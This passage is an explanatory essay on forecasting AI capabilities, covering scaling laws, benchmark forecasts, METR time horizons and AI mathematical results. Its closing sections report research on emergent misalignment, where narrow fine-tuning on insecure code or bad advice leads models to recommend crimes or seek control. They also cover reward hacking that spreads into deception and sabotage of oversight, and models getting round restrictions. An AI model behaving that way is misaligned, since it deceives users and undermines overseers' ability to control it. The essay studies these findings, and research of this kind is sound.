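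The 39% figure is easy to over-read because it counts how often one simple kind of curve fitted one collection of results. It also treats every S-shaped jump as a failure, although a forecaster who knows the curve's shape can sometimes predict it. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) got much better results under more controlled conditions in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They trained their own models with up to 17 billion parameters, kept the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed, and predicted scores directly from computation with much the same formula that OpenAI had used. For models with up to 6.7 times as much computation as those used to fit the formula, the average error over 12 benchmarks was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on the GSM8K mathematics problems.

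However, Krajewski and colleagues fitted their curves only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. Their success is therefore compatible with the 39%. Once an ability has clearly appeared, a careful developer can often predict how it will improve over a modest range.

Some of the apparent disorder may also come from badly trained small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws for loss to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters, and varied how many combinations of training settings, such as the size of each adjustment, they tried for each model. No law was visible with 4 combinations. It was visible but imprecise with 64, and accurate only with 256. Most researchers try far fewer than 256. Small models were also more sensitive to these settings than large ones, with 8% of combinations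 coming close to the best possible loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. Even with good settings, small errors in the fitted curve grow the further it is extended, so Lourie, Cho and colleagues advise against relying on long extrapolations alone.

### Giving small models some help

None of this helps when every small model scores zero, which is the case that worries people most. Two methods avoid this problem by making the task easier until small models can do some of it.

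Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, fine-tuned models on the task in question. This made the ability appear in weaker models, and more fine-tuning examples made it appear in weaker models still. They described the threshold by the loss E at which scores begin to rise:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + c

D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and c are constants. The researchers measured the threshold for different numbers of examples, then extended the curve down to the handful that fit in an ordinary prompt. They used this to forecast when the ability would appear without fine-tuning.

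They tested this on the public OpenLLaMA models. They fitted the curve to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters, which did little or no better than chance on four benchmarks, and checked the forecasts against models with 7 billion and 13 billion. All four forecasts came within 0.1 of the loss at which the ability really appeared. That margin is wider than it sounds. If the exponent in the scaling law is 0.08, bringing a loss of 2.0 down to 1.9 takes nearly twice the parameters. (Several of the forecasts were a good deal closer than 0.1.)

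Snell and colleagues also discarded the later checkpoints to see how early the method would have worked. It could forecast the threshold from models trained with about a quarter of the computation needed to reach it on MMLU and GSM8K, and about half on the other two benchmarks. They also applied the method to a hard programming test on which even the largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of the problems. They forecast that the ability would appear at around 325 billion parameters, but there was no LLaMA 2 model of that size to check this against.

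A forecast from models trained with a quarter of the computation may give warning only one model generation ahead. A newer method can give much earlier warning. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues gave models part of the solution to each problem. In one version, the prompt contained a worked solution with some of its words hidden. Without hints, models in the Delphi family scored close to zero on GSM8K until they were trained with about 10^22 operations. With half the words of the solution showing, every model trained with more than about 10^19 operations scored above 7%.

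Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help as well as with computation, so van Adrichem and colleagues put both into one formula. Leaving out the terms for a floor and a ceiling, it is:

accuracy = σ(b₁C + b₂H + b₃)

C is the logarithm of the training computation, H is the amount of help, σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and the other letters are fitted constants. Because the formula adds C and H, a given amount of help has the same effect as multiplying the computation by a fixed factor. For example, if showing a small model another tenth of the solution helps as much as tripling its computation, the same is true for a large model. A researcher can therefore fit the formula to small models given plenty of help, then set H to zero to predict how a large model will do without help.

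In the most impressive test, the hints came from a second model that could see the solution and influenced each token the first model wrote. Using only models trained with up to 10^20 operations, the researchers forecast the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10^23, a thousand times as many. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of the true score, 25.9%, while the forecast from an ordinary curve fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median forecasting error from 21 points to 4.3.

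These results undermine the claim that a score of zero is useless for forecasting. They are a weaker test than OpenAI's in one respect, because the large models already existed and the researchers could compare different ways of fitting the curve. The method also usually requires written solutions, which are available for school mathematics but not for a problem that no one has solved.

### Predicting one score from others

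Outside researchers seldom have the money to train a series of models, so Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used 77 public models from 21 families. Plotted against computation, the scores would not follow a single trend, because some families score much higher than others with the same computation. But scores on different benchmarks rose and fell together. Three underlying factors accounted for about 97% of the variation in scores between models, and the first, a sort of general ability, accounted for nearly 80%.

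Within each family, this general ability rose steadily with the logarithm of computation. Ruan and colleagues could therefore treat the families as differing only in how fast they gained this ability as computation increased, and use all the models to draw a single curve for each difficult task. They fitted the curves to 47 weaker models and tested them on 30 stronger ones. The tasks included unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, both on Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities. With so many models, the jumps became smooth S-shaped curves, and they could often predict where the steep part would begin from models that did only slightly better than chance. The formulas they published in May 2024 also gave accurate predictions for models released over the following months, including Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters.

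The same approach, with a curve fitted only to weaker models, predicted GPT-4's performance on tests in which a model acts as an agent over many steps. But OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training computation, so the prediction started from GPT-4's scores on ordinary benchmarks, which could be measured only after the model was trained. This shows that a few simple tests can reveal a lot about a finished model.

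Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) looked for better early predictors of benchmark scores than loss on general text in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. They ran a model on expert-written solutions and measured how well it predicted each step, for example by checking whether the expert's next word was among the model's five most likely guesses. A model that can't solve a problem may still give the right step a high probability. The researchers used the first 80,000 training steps of one run to forecast scores on ten benchmarks after 1.4 million training steps, about 18 times as far. The typical error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast based on loss and 5.5 for one based on the amount of computation.

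The new measure was the most accurate on only five of the ten benchmarks. Its main advantage was avoiding the largest errors. It was off by at most about 7 points, while each of the older methods was off by about 13 on at least one benchmark. All these forecasts were for a single model with 7 billion parameters, on fairly easy multiple-choice tests. Patel and colleagues had not tried forecasting scores on hard reasoning or agent tasks.

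A neural network can also do the forecasting. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes one trained on the past scores and losses of public models. Its average error on 66 tasks was 2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped curve, and it also worked on model families it had not been trained on.

### When training methods improve

A forecast from smaller models assumes that developers will train the larger one in roughly the same way. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested how long this assumption holds. They collected scores for about 7,000 models released between 2022 and 2026. For each of six benchmarks, they drew a curve that should lie above the scores of 98% of models trained with a given amount of computation. The curve estimates the best score developers can reasonably hope for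 after all the training that follows the initial run.

The researchers then fitted the curves to older models and checked how many newer ones stayed below them. On four of the six benchmarks, the share was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. They only compared models within the range of computation that the older models covered, so they tested whether a forecast holds over time but not whether it extends to larger models.

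The curve for hard mathematics problems kept moving up. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that relies more on knowledge than the mathematics problems do, the best attainable score rose from 15% to 52%. A forecast from the early models that this level of mathematics required a much larger network would have been badly wrong, however well the curve fitted. Zhang and colleagues warn that a new kind of training could raise any of their curves in the same way. Their method would detect the change only after the better models had appeared.

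### Predicting the moment during training

A developer can also watch a model while it trains and try to predict when an ability will arrive. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) did this for induction heads, which let a network copy from earlier text. Induction heads rely on a previous-token head, which forms first and so might give early warning of them.

Howe trained 30 small transformers on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. All of them learned to copy, at times ranging from step 5,650 to step 7,400. Aoyama and colleagues' formula for when induction heads form would predict the same step for all 30, because it uses only the training settings. The step at which the previous-token head formed was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.977 with the step at which copying appeared. It typically came 975 steps earlier, a lead of about 15% of the run.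 A rule based on the training loss had an equally high correlation but gave only 50 steps' notice, when the change was already under way.

To check whether the previous-token head gives false alarms as a warning signal, Howe trained networks that could not learn to copy, either because their training text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. There were no false alarms in these 15 runs. Howe then held the rule fixed and tested it on new networks, first with a wider design and then with a different artificial language. Copying appeared within the predicted 300-step period in 19 of 20 runs.

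Next, Howe designed a language to defeat the rule. In this language, knowing the previous token directly helped a network predict the next one, so the previous-token head formed even in networks that never learned to copy. The rule gave a false alarm in all 10 runs where copying was impossible. Howe fixed it by requiring both the previous-token head and a slight improvement at copying. The combined rule gave no false alarms and typically gave 1,900 steps' warning in that language.

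The fixed interval of 975 steps failed too. Halving the size of the adjustments made during training, or the amount of text processed before each one, more than doubled the gap between the warning and the ability. The warning's timing was steadier when measured as a proportion of the training needed for the ability to appear, though nobody knows why. Across 80 runs, the warning typically came 84% of the way to that point, and a rule based on this proportion was right in all five runs of a further test.

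Howe's study is unusually careful about false alarms, and it shows that an abrupt change can come with warning. But it covers one ability in very small networks, and researchers had known for years how that ability works. Without that knowledge, Howe could not have chosen the signal or understood why it failed in the trap language. Howe says that most of the abilities people worry about have no known precursor. A company training its largest model also doesn't have 30 identical runs to calibrate the warning.

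### Knowing what to look for

All these methods start with an ability that somebody has already named and can test, so they cannot forecast one that nobody has thought of. Snell and colleagues needed a few hundred examples of the task, van Adrichem and colleagues needed solutions, and Howe needed to know which part of the network to watch. A developer worried about software attacks can meet most of these requirements, since many known security flaws can be used to build a test.

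Comparing models by their loss partly solves this problem. Du and colleagues found that models of different sizes do about equally well at the same loss, and evidence that Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on suggests this also holds across designs, as long as the training data are the same. A developer who had thoroughly tested one model would then know roughly what to expect from any other at that loss, including abilities that came as a surprise the first time, apart from chance differences between runs. But the next large model will usually have a lower loss than any model tested so far.

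## Did forecasters foresee the advances of 2025 and 2026?

Forecasters of AI progress often extend a recent trend or judge how hard a task looks, rather than using a formula fitted to smaller models. Several groups have recorded such forecasts since 2022, and enough time has passed to compare many of them with what happened.

### Forecasts from 2022

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity. Its 169 participants included specialists and "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

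| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (the 57-subject exam) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually captured. On the 38 questions with known answers, individual participants failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly. Participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so we can't tell from this record whose fears about AI are justified.

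### Forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, a publication about AI progress. They were more excited about AI than most. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts for the end of the year with the results:

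| Benchmark | Starting score | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, where 1 matches a human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

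This is a good record for a year in which most of the scores rose a great deal. The forecasts were least accurate on hacking. Some forecasters had argued that the tasks looked hard without checking how fast scores were already rising, and many thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny.

Forecasters also underestimated how much models could help someone make biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its models' rating for this ability from medium to high during 2025, which it did. Forecasters seem to have been right to doubt that models would invent new kinds of weapon, but they had also doubted that models would give meaningful help to people with only basic training. They did better on OpenAI's ratings for hacking and for acting without supervision, giving 60% and 65% chances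 of increases, both of which happened.

The forecasters' largest error was about revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion.

Others were too optimistic about benchmarks. The *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* on the forecasting site Metaculus recorded a forecast of 65.7% for FrontierMath, though from only 15 people. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicted 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of that year, but the best model reached 74.5%. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as they had described. They later added that the pace looked closer to 75% with data up to July 2026.

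By the autumn of 2026, forecasters had clearly underestimated AI progress more often than they had overestimated it. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they promised something within six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have worked pretty well. He says he also underestimated progress, although critics had accused him of falling for hype in his March 2025 forecasts.

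### How long a task can AI complete?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares them by the length of the tasks they can do. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to a model. A model usually does worse on longer tasks, so METR fits an S-shaped curve:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a time horizon of one hour may finish an hour-long task in minutes, because task length is measured by the time a person needs.

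In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that it had doubled roughly every seven months for six years. Extending that trend by 20 months gives about 7 hours for November 2026. The actual figure was up to 27 hours, measured on a new set of harder tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). That is an average doubling time of 4.2 months, and Kinniment and colleagues put the latest doubling time at 3.6 months.

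The trend sped up rather than jumped. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* had reported the change earlier in 2026, when horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It also predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, as companies ran out of room to increase their spending on reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. A doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not come by November.

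*AI 2027* correctly predicted that the trend would speed up. At the start of 2026, the horizon for 80% success was growing at 1.04 times the pace of its model's central path. (The published graph contained an error, and actual growth was 0.66 times the pace it showed.) A panel of experts seems to have expected the trend to slow down. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert thought that AI would reach a horizon of eight hours at 80% success by 2030, up from 1.5 hours. That increase would take nine months if the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, and 17 months even at the old rate. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037.

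One possible cause of the speed-up is AI's help in developing better AI, which would make old trends a poor guide. METR examined the extent of this help at Anthropic in November 2026. According to Cotra's summary of the findings, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), progress at the company had been about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year before, and AI's contribution was probably the main reason it was still going at that pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Cotra thinks the result points to much earlier dates for very powerful AI than most outside forecasters have given.

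The 27-hour horizon is uncertain and hard to interpret. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put the 27 hours anywhere from 12 to 62. Equal multiples of task length also aren't equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as those taking 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

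Everyday work also differs from METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use their own models. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as the horizon observed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. METR found a similar weakness when it set tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of them useful. A forecaster who expected AI to transform coding before it could choose a good research question would have been about right.

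### Two benchmarks that went from almost nothing to almost everything

Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, began as 50 research-level problems, some of which would take an expert weeks to solve. The best score in July 2025 was about 5%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports 13% for GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026.

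Percentages make this hard to judge, because a score can't keep rising at the same rate as it approaches 100%. It helps to convert them into the number of right answers for each wrong one:

| Date | Best score | Right answers per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 5% | 0.05 |
| October 2025 | 13% | 0.15 |
| March 2026 | 38% | 0.6 |
| September 2026 | 97.6% | 41 |

The last column grew about twelvefold in the first eight months. If that rate had continued, the score would have been about 79% in September and about 90% by the end of the year. So anyone who extended the curve in March would have expected most of the rise. Traders on the prediction market Manifold were more cautious. At one point, *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* showed a 4% chance of a score of 90% or more by the end of 2026, and 60% to 80% as the most likely range.

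The remaining gap between 79% and 97.6% probably reflects both real acceleration and better measurement. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that a June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. A model can't reliably score a point on a problem with a wrong answer key, so earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested. The revised tier has only about 40 problems, and one more mistake would have halved the 41 in the table.

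Tier 4 also covers a narrow range of difficulty, so scores on it can rise suddenly, as with the athlete's one-metre hurdle. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a harder test, made up of 68 unsolved problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model had $300 of computation per problem, and only proofs that a computer could check were accepted. GPT-6 Astra, which had got nearly everything right on Tier 4, solved 3% of the problems.

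Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. The benchmark places a model in unfamiliar environments, similar to simple video games, where it has to work out what to do. When the ARC Prize Foundation released *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Two measurements eight months apart can't show whether scores jumped or climbed very steeply. But a steep climb would be expected, because the test has no problems beyond human ability that would hold down the score of a model that reaches human level.

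### The wave of mathematical results

FrontierMath's problems have known answers, but in the second half of 2026 AI began solving famous problems that nobody had solved. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a whole year was four. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers and one of seven problems with a million-dollar Millennium Prize.

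Experts had thought such a result likely, but not soon. A year earlier, the median expert in the survey described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. If the chance were the same every year, it would be about 6% a year. Experts who expected AI to keep improving would presumably have given the first year less.

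Many mathematicians were also astonished when OpenAI released results on 372 open problems on October 6. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) quotes Tim Santens, who had thought one of the theorems was "complete science fiction".

Of all the advances here, this is the strongest candidate for a real jump, but two features of the count exaggerate it. First, the count includes only open problems, which the best human experts have failed to solve, so a model could improve for years, from school exercises to Olympiad gold, without adding to it. Once the model surpassed the experts on even some kinds of problem, it could start on a backlog that had built up over decades. Second, a company that publishes hundreds of results on one day can make months of work look like a single event.

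*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to its model, so the 372 were only roughly 9%. Of the 372, the model fully solved 63% and solved special cases of another 27%. Nobody has published an older model's results on the same 4,000 problems, so we can't tell whether the improvement was steady or sudden.

Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that researchers acknowledged using AI in 4% of new mathematics preprints in April 2026 and 25% in August. In 6% of the August preprints, they credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. Anyone following these figures would have known before October that AI's role in mathematics was changing, but could not have predicted from them that the Riemann hypothesis would be proved by Christmas.

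### Better results without a larger model

Much of the progress of 2025 and 2026 came from sources that scaling laws for loss don't cover. One was chain-of-thought prompting, already familiar in 2022, which gets a model to write out its steps. Reinforcement learning then trained models to do this without being prompted to. In this training, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and the steps in the successful attempts are made more probable.

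Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all weighted towards programming and mathematics. It found no clear speed-up on a fourth, WeirdML V2, where models had no outside tools and companies had done less reinforcement learning, although the data for that measure were thin. A forecaster who looked only at model size would have missed both the speed-up and how uneven it was.

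Companies can also use more computation on each answer. Suppose a model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts. In 100 attempts, it has an 87% chance of solving it at least once. In mathematics, a proof checker can identify a correct attempt, so the ability goes from nearly useless to fairly dependable with no change to the model. The extra attempts are of little use if nobody can tell which one is right.

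Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has. Methods include better prompts, tools such as web search, a little fine-tuning, and "scaffolds", which are programs that manage a model's prompts, tools and repeated attempts. Reinforcement learning is a borderline case, because it changes the parameters a lot and may teach a new ability as well as draw out an old one.

Elicitation can produce large gains. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3, and 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of research on AI systems that make forecasts, estimates that a good scaffold is equivalent to about nine months of progress in the underlying models. On the original FrontierMath, a ChatGPT agent solved 14 problems that no other model had. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* notes that only the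 agent had a web search tool. It also shows that repeated runs have limits, since 32 full runs of GPT-5 produced only one solution that had not turned up in some other run.

Differences in how a model is tested make it harder to say what it could do at a given date, and a forecaster can get its benchmark score wrong without misjudging its ability. OpenAI and Epoch AI got different FrontierMath scores for OpenAI's o3. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a stronger scaffold, more computation per answer or a different selection of problems.

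The clearest case of an overlooked ability involves an open mathematics problem that GPT-5.4 Pro solved in March 2026. AI Beat's *When an AI writes the math paper* (2026) reports that Epoch AI then tried the same problem on other models with its own scaffold. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the ordinary version of GPT-5.4 could all solve it with suitable prompting. These three models already had the ability, but nobody had known because they hadn't been prompted in the right way.

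## Do unforeseen abilities lead to unforeseen behaviour?

When a model solves a famous mathematical problem years before experts thought it would, they have underestimated its abilities, but they may still be right about how it will behave. The common argument for expecting trouble therefore depends on a link between unforeseen abilities and unforeseen behaviour.

An unforeseen ability doesn't always lead to unforeseen behaviour. GPT-3's skill at three-digit sums was unexpected, but being able to add doesn't make a model more likely to mislead its users. Models that perform equally well can also behave differently. Some small networks did equally well on familiar English sentences but followed different rules on new ones.

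Dispositions are also harder to test than abilities. *Investigating models for misalignment*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, explains that researchers have to find out whether a model will misbehave when it gets the chance, not just whether it can. One success shows that a model has an ability, but to find a bad tendency, a tester has to think of the circumstances that would bring it out, and the model has to behave as it would outside a test.

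*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines predictability as how well people can anticipate important outcomes, such as performance and safety, which doesn't require predicting a model's every word. It gives the example of six self-driving systems with the same average performance, 62.5%. One does worse as roads get more winding, so its owner can avoid mountain trips, while another fails without any simple pattern. Similarly, a model that misbehaves only when its task is impossible would be easier to manage than one that misbehaves equally often but at random.

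### Old tendencies with larger effects

In the simplest case, a model's behaviour changes because its abilities improve, even though its disposition stays the same. Suppose a model tries a forbidden shortcut in 5% of difficult tasks, and the shortcut works 1% of the time. The model gets round its restrictions in one difficult task in 2,000. If the next model tries just as often but succeeds half the time, it gets round them in one in 40. Someone who counted only successes would conclude that misconduct had become 50 times as common, although the rate of attempts had not changed.

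Unforeseen abilities can lead to unforeseen behaviour even as a model's dispositions improve. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described the model as apparently its best-aligned release so far, meaning it acted as its developers intended more reliably than earlier models did. But it still sometimes took worrying actions to get past obstacles, as Claude Opus 4.6 had, and its greater skill at software and computer security made it better at working around restrictions.

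If an ability appears suddenly, the damage that an existing tendency can do may also rise suddenly. This is the strongest reason to think that unforeseen abilities matter for safety. Developers may still get some warning if they can observe the tendency in a weaker model whose attempts fail.

### Insecure code and broad misconduct

Sometimes a model's behaviour changes in ways that its training doesn't seem to explain. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could make it behave badly on subjects unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

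Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the request had not asked for. The fine-tuned model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in answer to unrelated questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, and 6% of the time on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded nonsensical answers.

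In the experiment's most informative comparison, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned other copies of the model on insecure code that the user had requested for a class on security, and the broad misconduct largely disappeared. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that copies trained on secure code did not show it either. The insecure code was much the same whether or not the user had asked for it, so the code alone can't explain the misconduct. The request changed what the code implied about whoever wrote it.

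The result varies a good deal between models. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that in the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, insecure code had this effect only on versions specialised for programming. Other kinds of bad example have the effect in more models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) report that Turner and colleagues produced it in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, and at rates of 40% in models with 14 billion. Emergent misalignment doesn't require a large model, so it isn't an emergent ability in the usual sense. It doesn't require a new ability either, since GPT-4o could already write a villain's lines when asked, and fine-tuning made it do so without being asked.

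Wang and colleagues at OpenAI call the result surprising because "producing insecure code" and "being generally evil" seem such different things. Surprise expressed afterwards is weaker evidence than a forecast recorded beforehand, like those for benchmark scores. But the experiment shows that a developer can know exactly what is in the fine-tuning data and still be wrong about what the model will learn from it.

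### Bad advice and villains

Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on wrong advice, like fine-tuning on insecure code, can cause broad misconduct. This happened when they trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in each of eight subjects, including health, law, mathematics and car maintenance, but not when they used correct advice on the same subjects. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtle errors caused slightly more misconduct than absurd ones.

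To find out what had changed, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into patterns called features. Each feature tends to be active in a particular kind of text. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad fine-tuning. They then strengthened or weakened these one at a time to see which affected the model's behaviour, and ended up with ten.

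The most powerful feature, called the "toxic persona", was most active in text quoting morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Several other features were linked to sarcasm. Some reasoning models that had learned to give bad answers wrote in their reasoning that they were playing a "bad boy" character.

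Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice rewards any change that makes bad advice more likely. One such change is strengthening a character who gives bad advice, and that character also does other bad things. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the likely sources of similar features in four open models, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Strengthening individual features made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

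This could also explain why it matters that the user asked for insecure code. Imagine someone trying to work out from a series of answers whether their writer is malicious or helpful:

odds after n answers = odds before × r^n

Here r is the probability that a malicious writer would give each answer, divided by the probability that a helpful writer would. If the odds of malice start at one in a million and r is 2, 20 answers are enough to make malice as likely as not. If a teacher asked for the flawed code, a helpful writer would supply it too, so r is close to 1 and even thousands of answers change the odds little. Training may have a similar effect, though it doesn't literally perform this calculation.

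Nadaf contrasts this account with one in which broad misconduct is a side effect of adjustments that train a model to write bad code but happen to alter other behaviour too. To test the two accounts, he ran the same answers through a 14-billion-parameter model twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as cautious. The differences in the model's internal activity gave him a pattern that existed before any bad fine-tuning. Removing this pattern throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random pattern of the same size made no difference. Adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

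That is good evidence that bad fine-tuning uses something already in the model. But removing the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on. Nadaf also failed to reproduce, in the model's answers, the difference Betley and colleagues found. His copies trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the teaching version 4.5% to 8.0%. The expected difference appeared only in measurements of how the first training step changed the probabilities of good and bad answers.

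*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) concludes that researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread so widely. They have tested the competing explanations on different models and data, which makes the results hard to compare. The kind of misconduct also depends on the training. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control or invade people's privacy, while models trained on bad advice tend to recommend harmful things. Someone who fine-tunes a model on bad examples should now expect trouble, but can't yet reliably predict how much or what kind.

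### Learning to cheat

Few developers would deliberately fine-tune a model on bad advice. They are much more likely to reward bad behaviour by accident. In reinforcement learning, a model may find a way to get a high score without doing the task properly, for instance by writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't work. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Wang and colleagues examined a model that had been learning to cheat on real programming problems. It scored 0% on their main test of misconduct, which covers malice and encouragement of illegal or unethical acts. However, the cheating had spread to related kinds of dishonesty. The model had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, meaning the checks people use to control a model. The toxic persona feature had also become more active.

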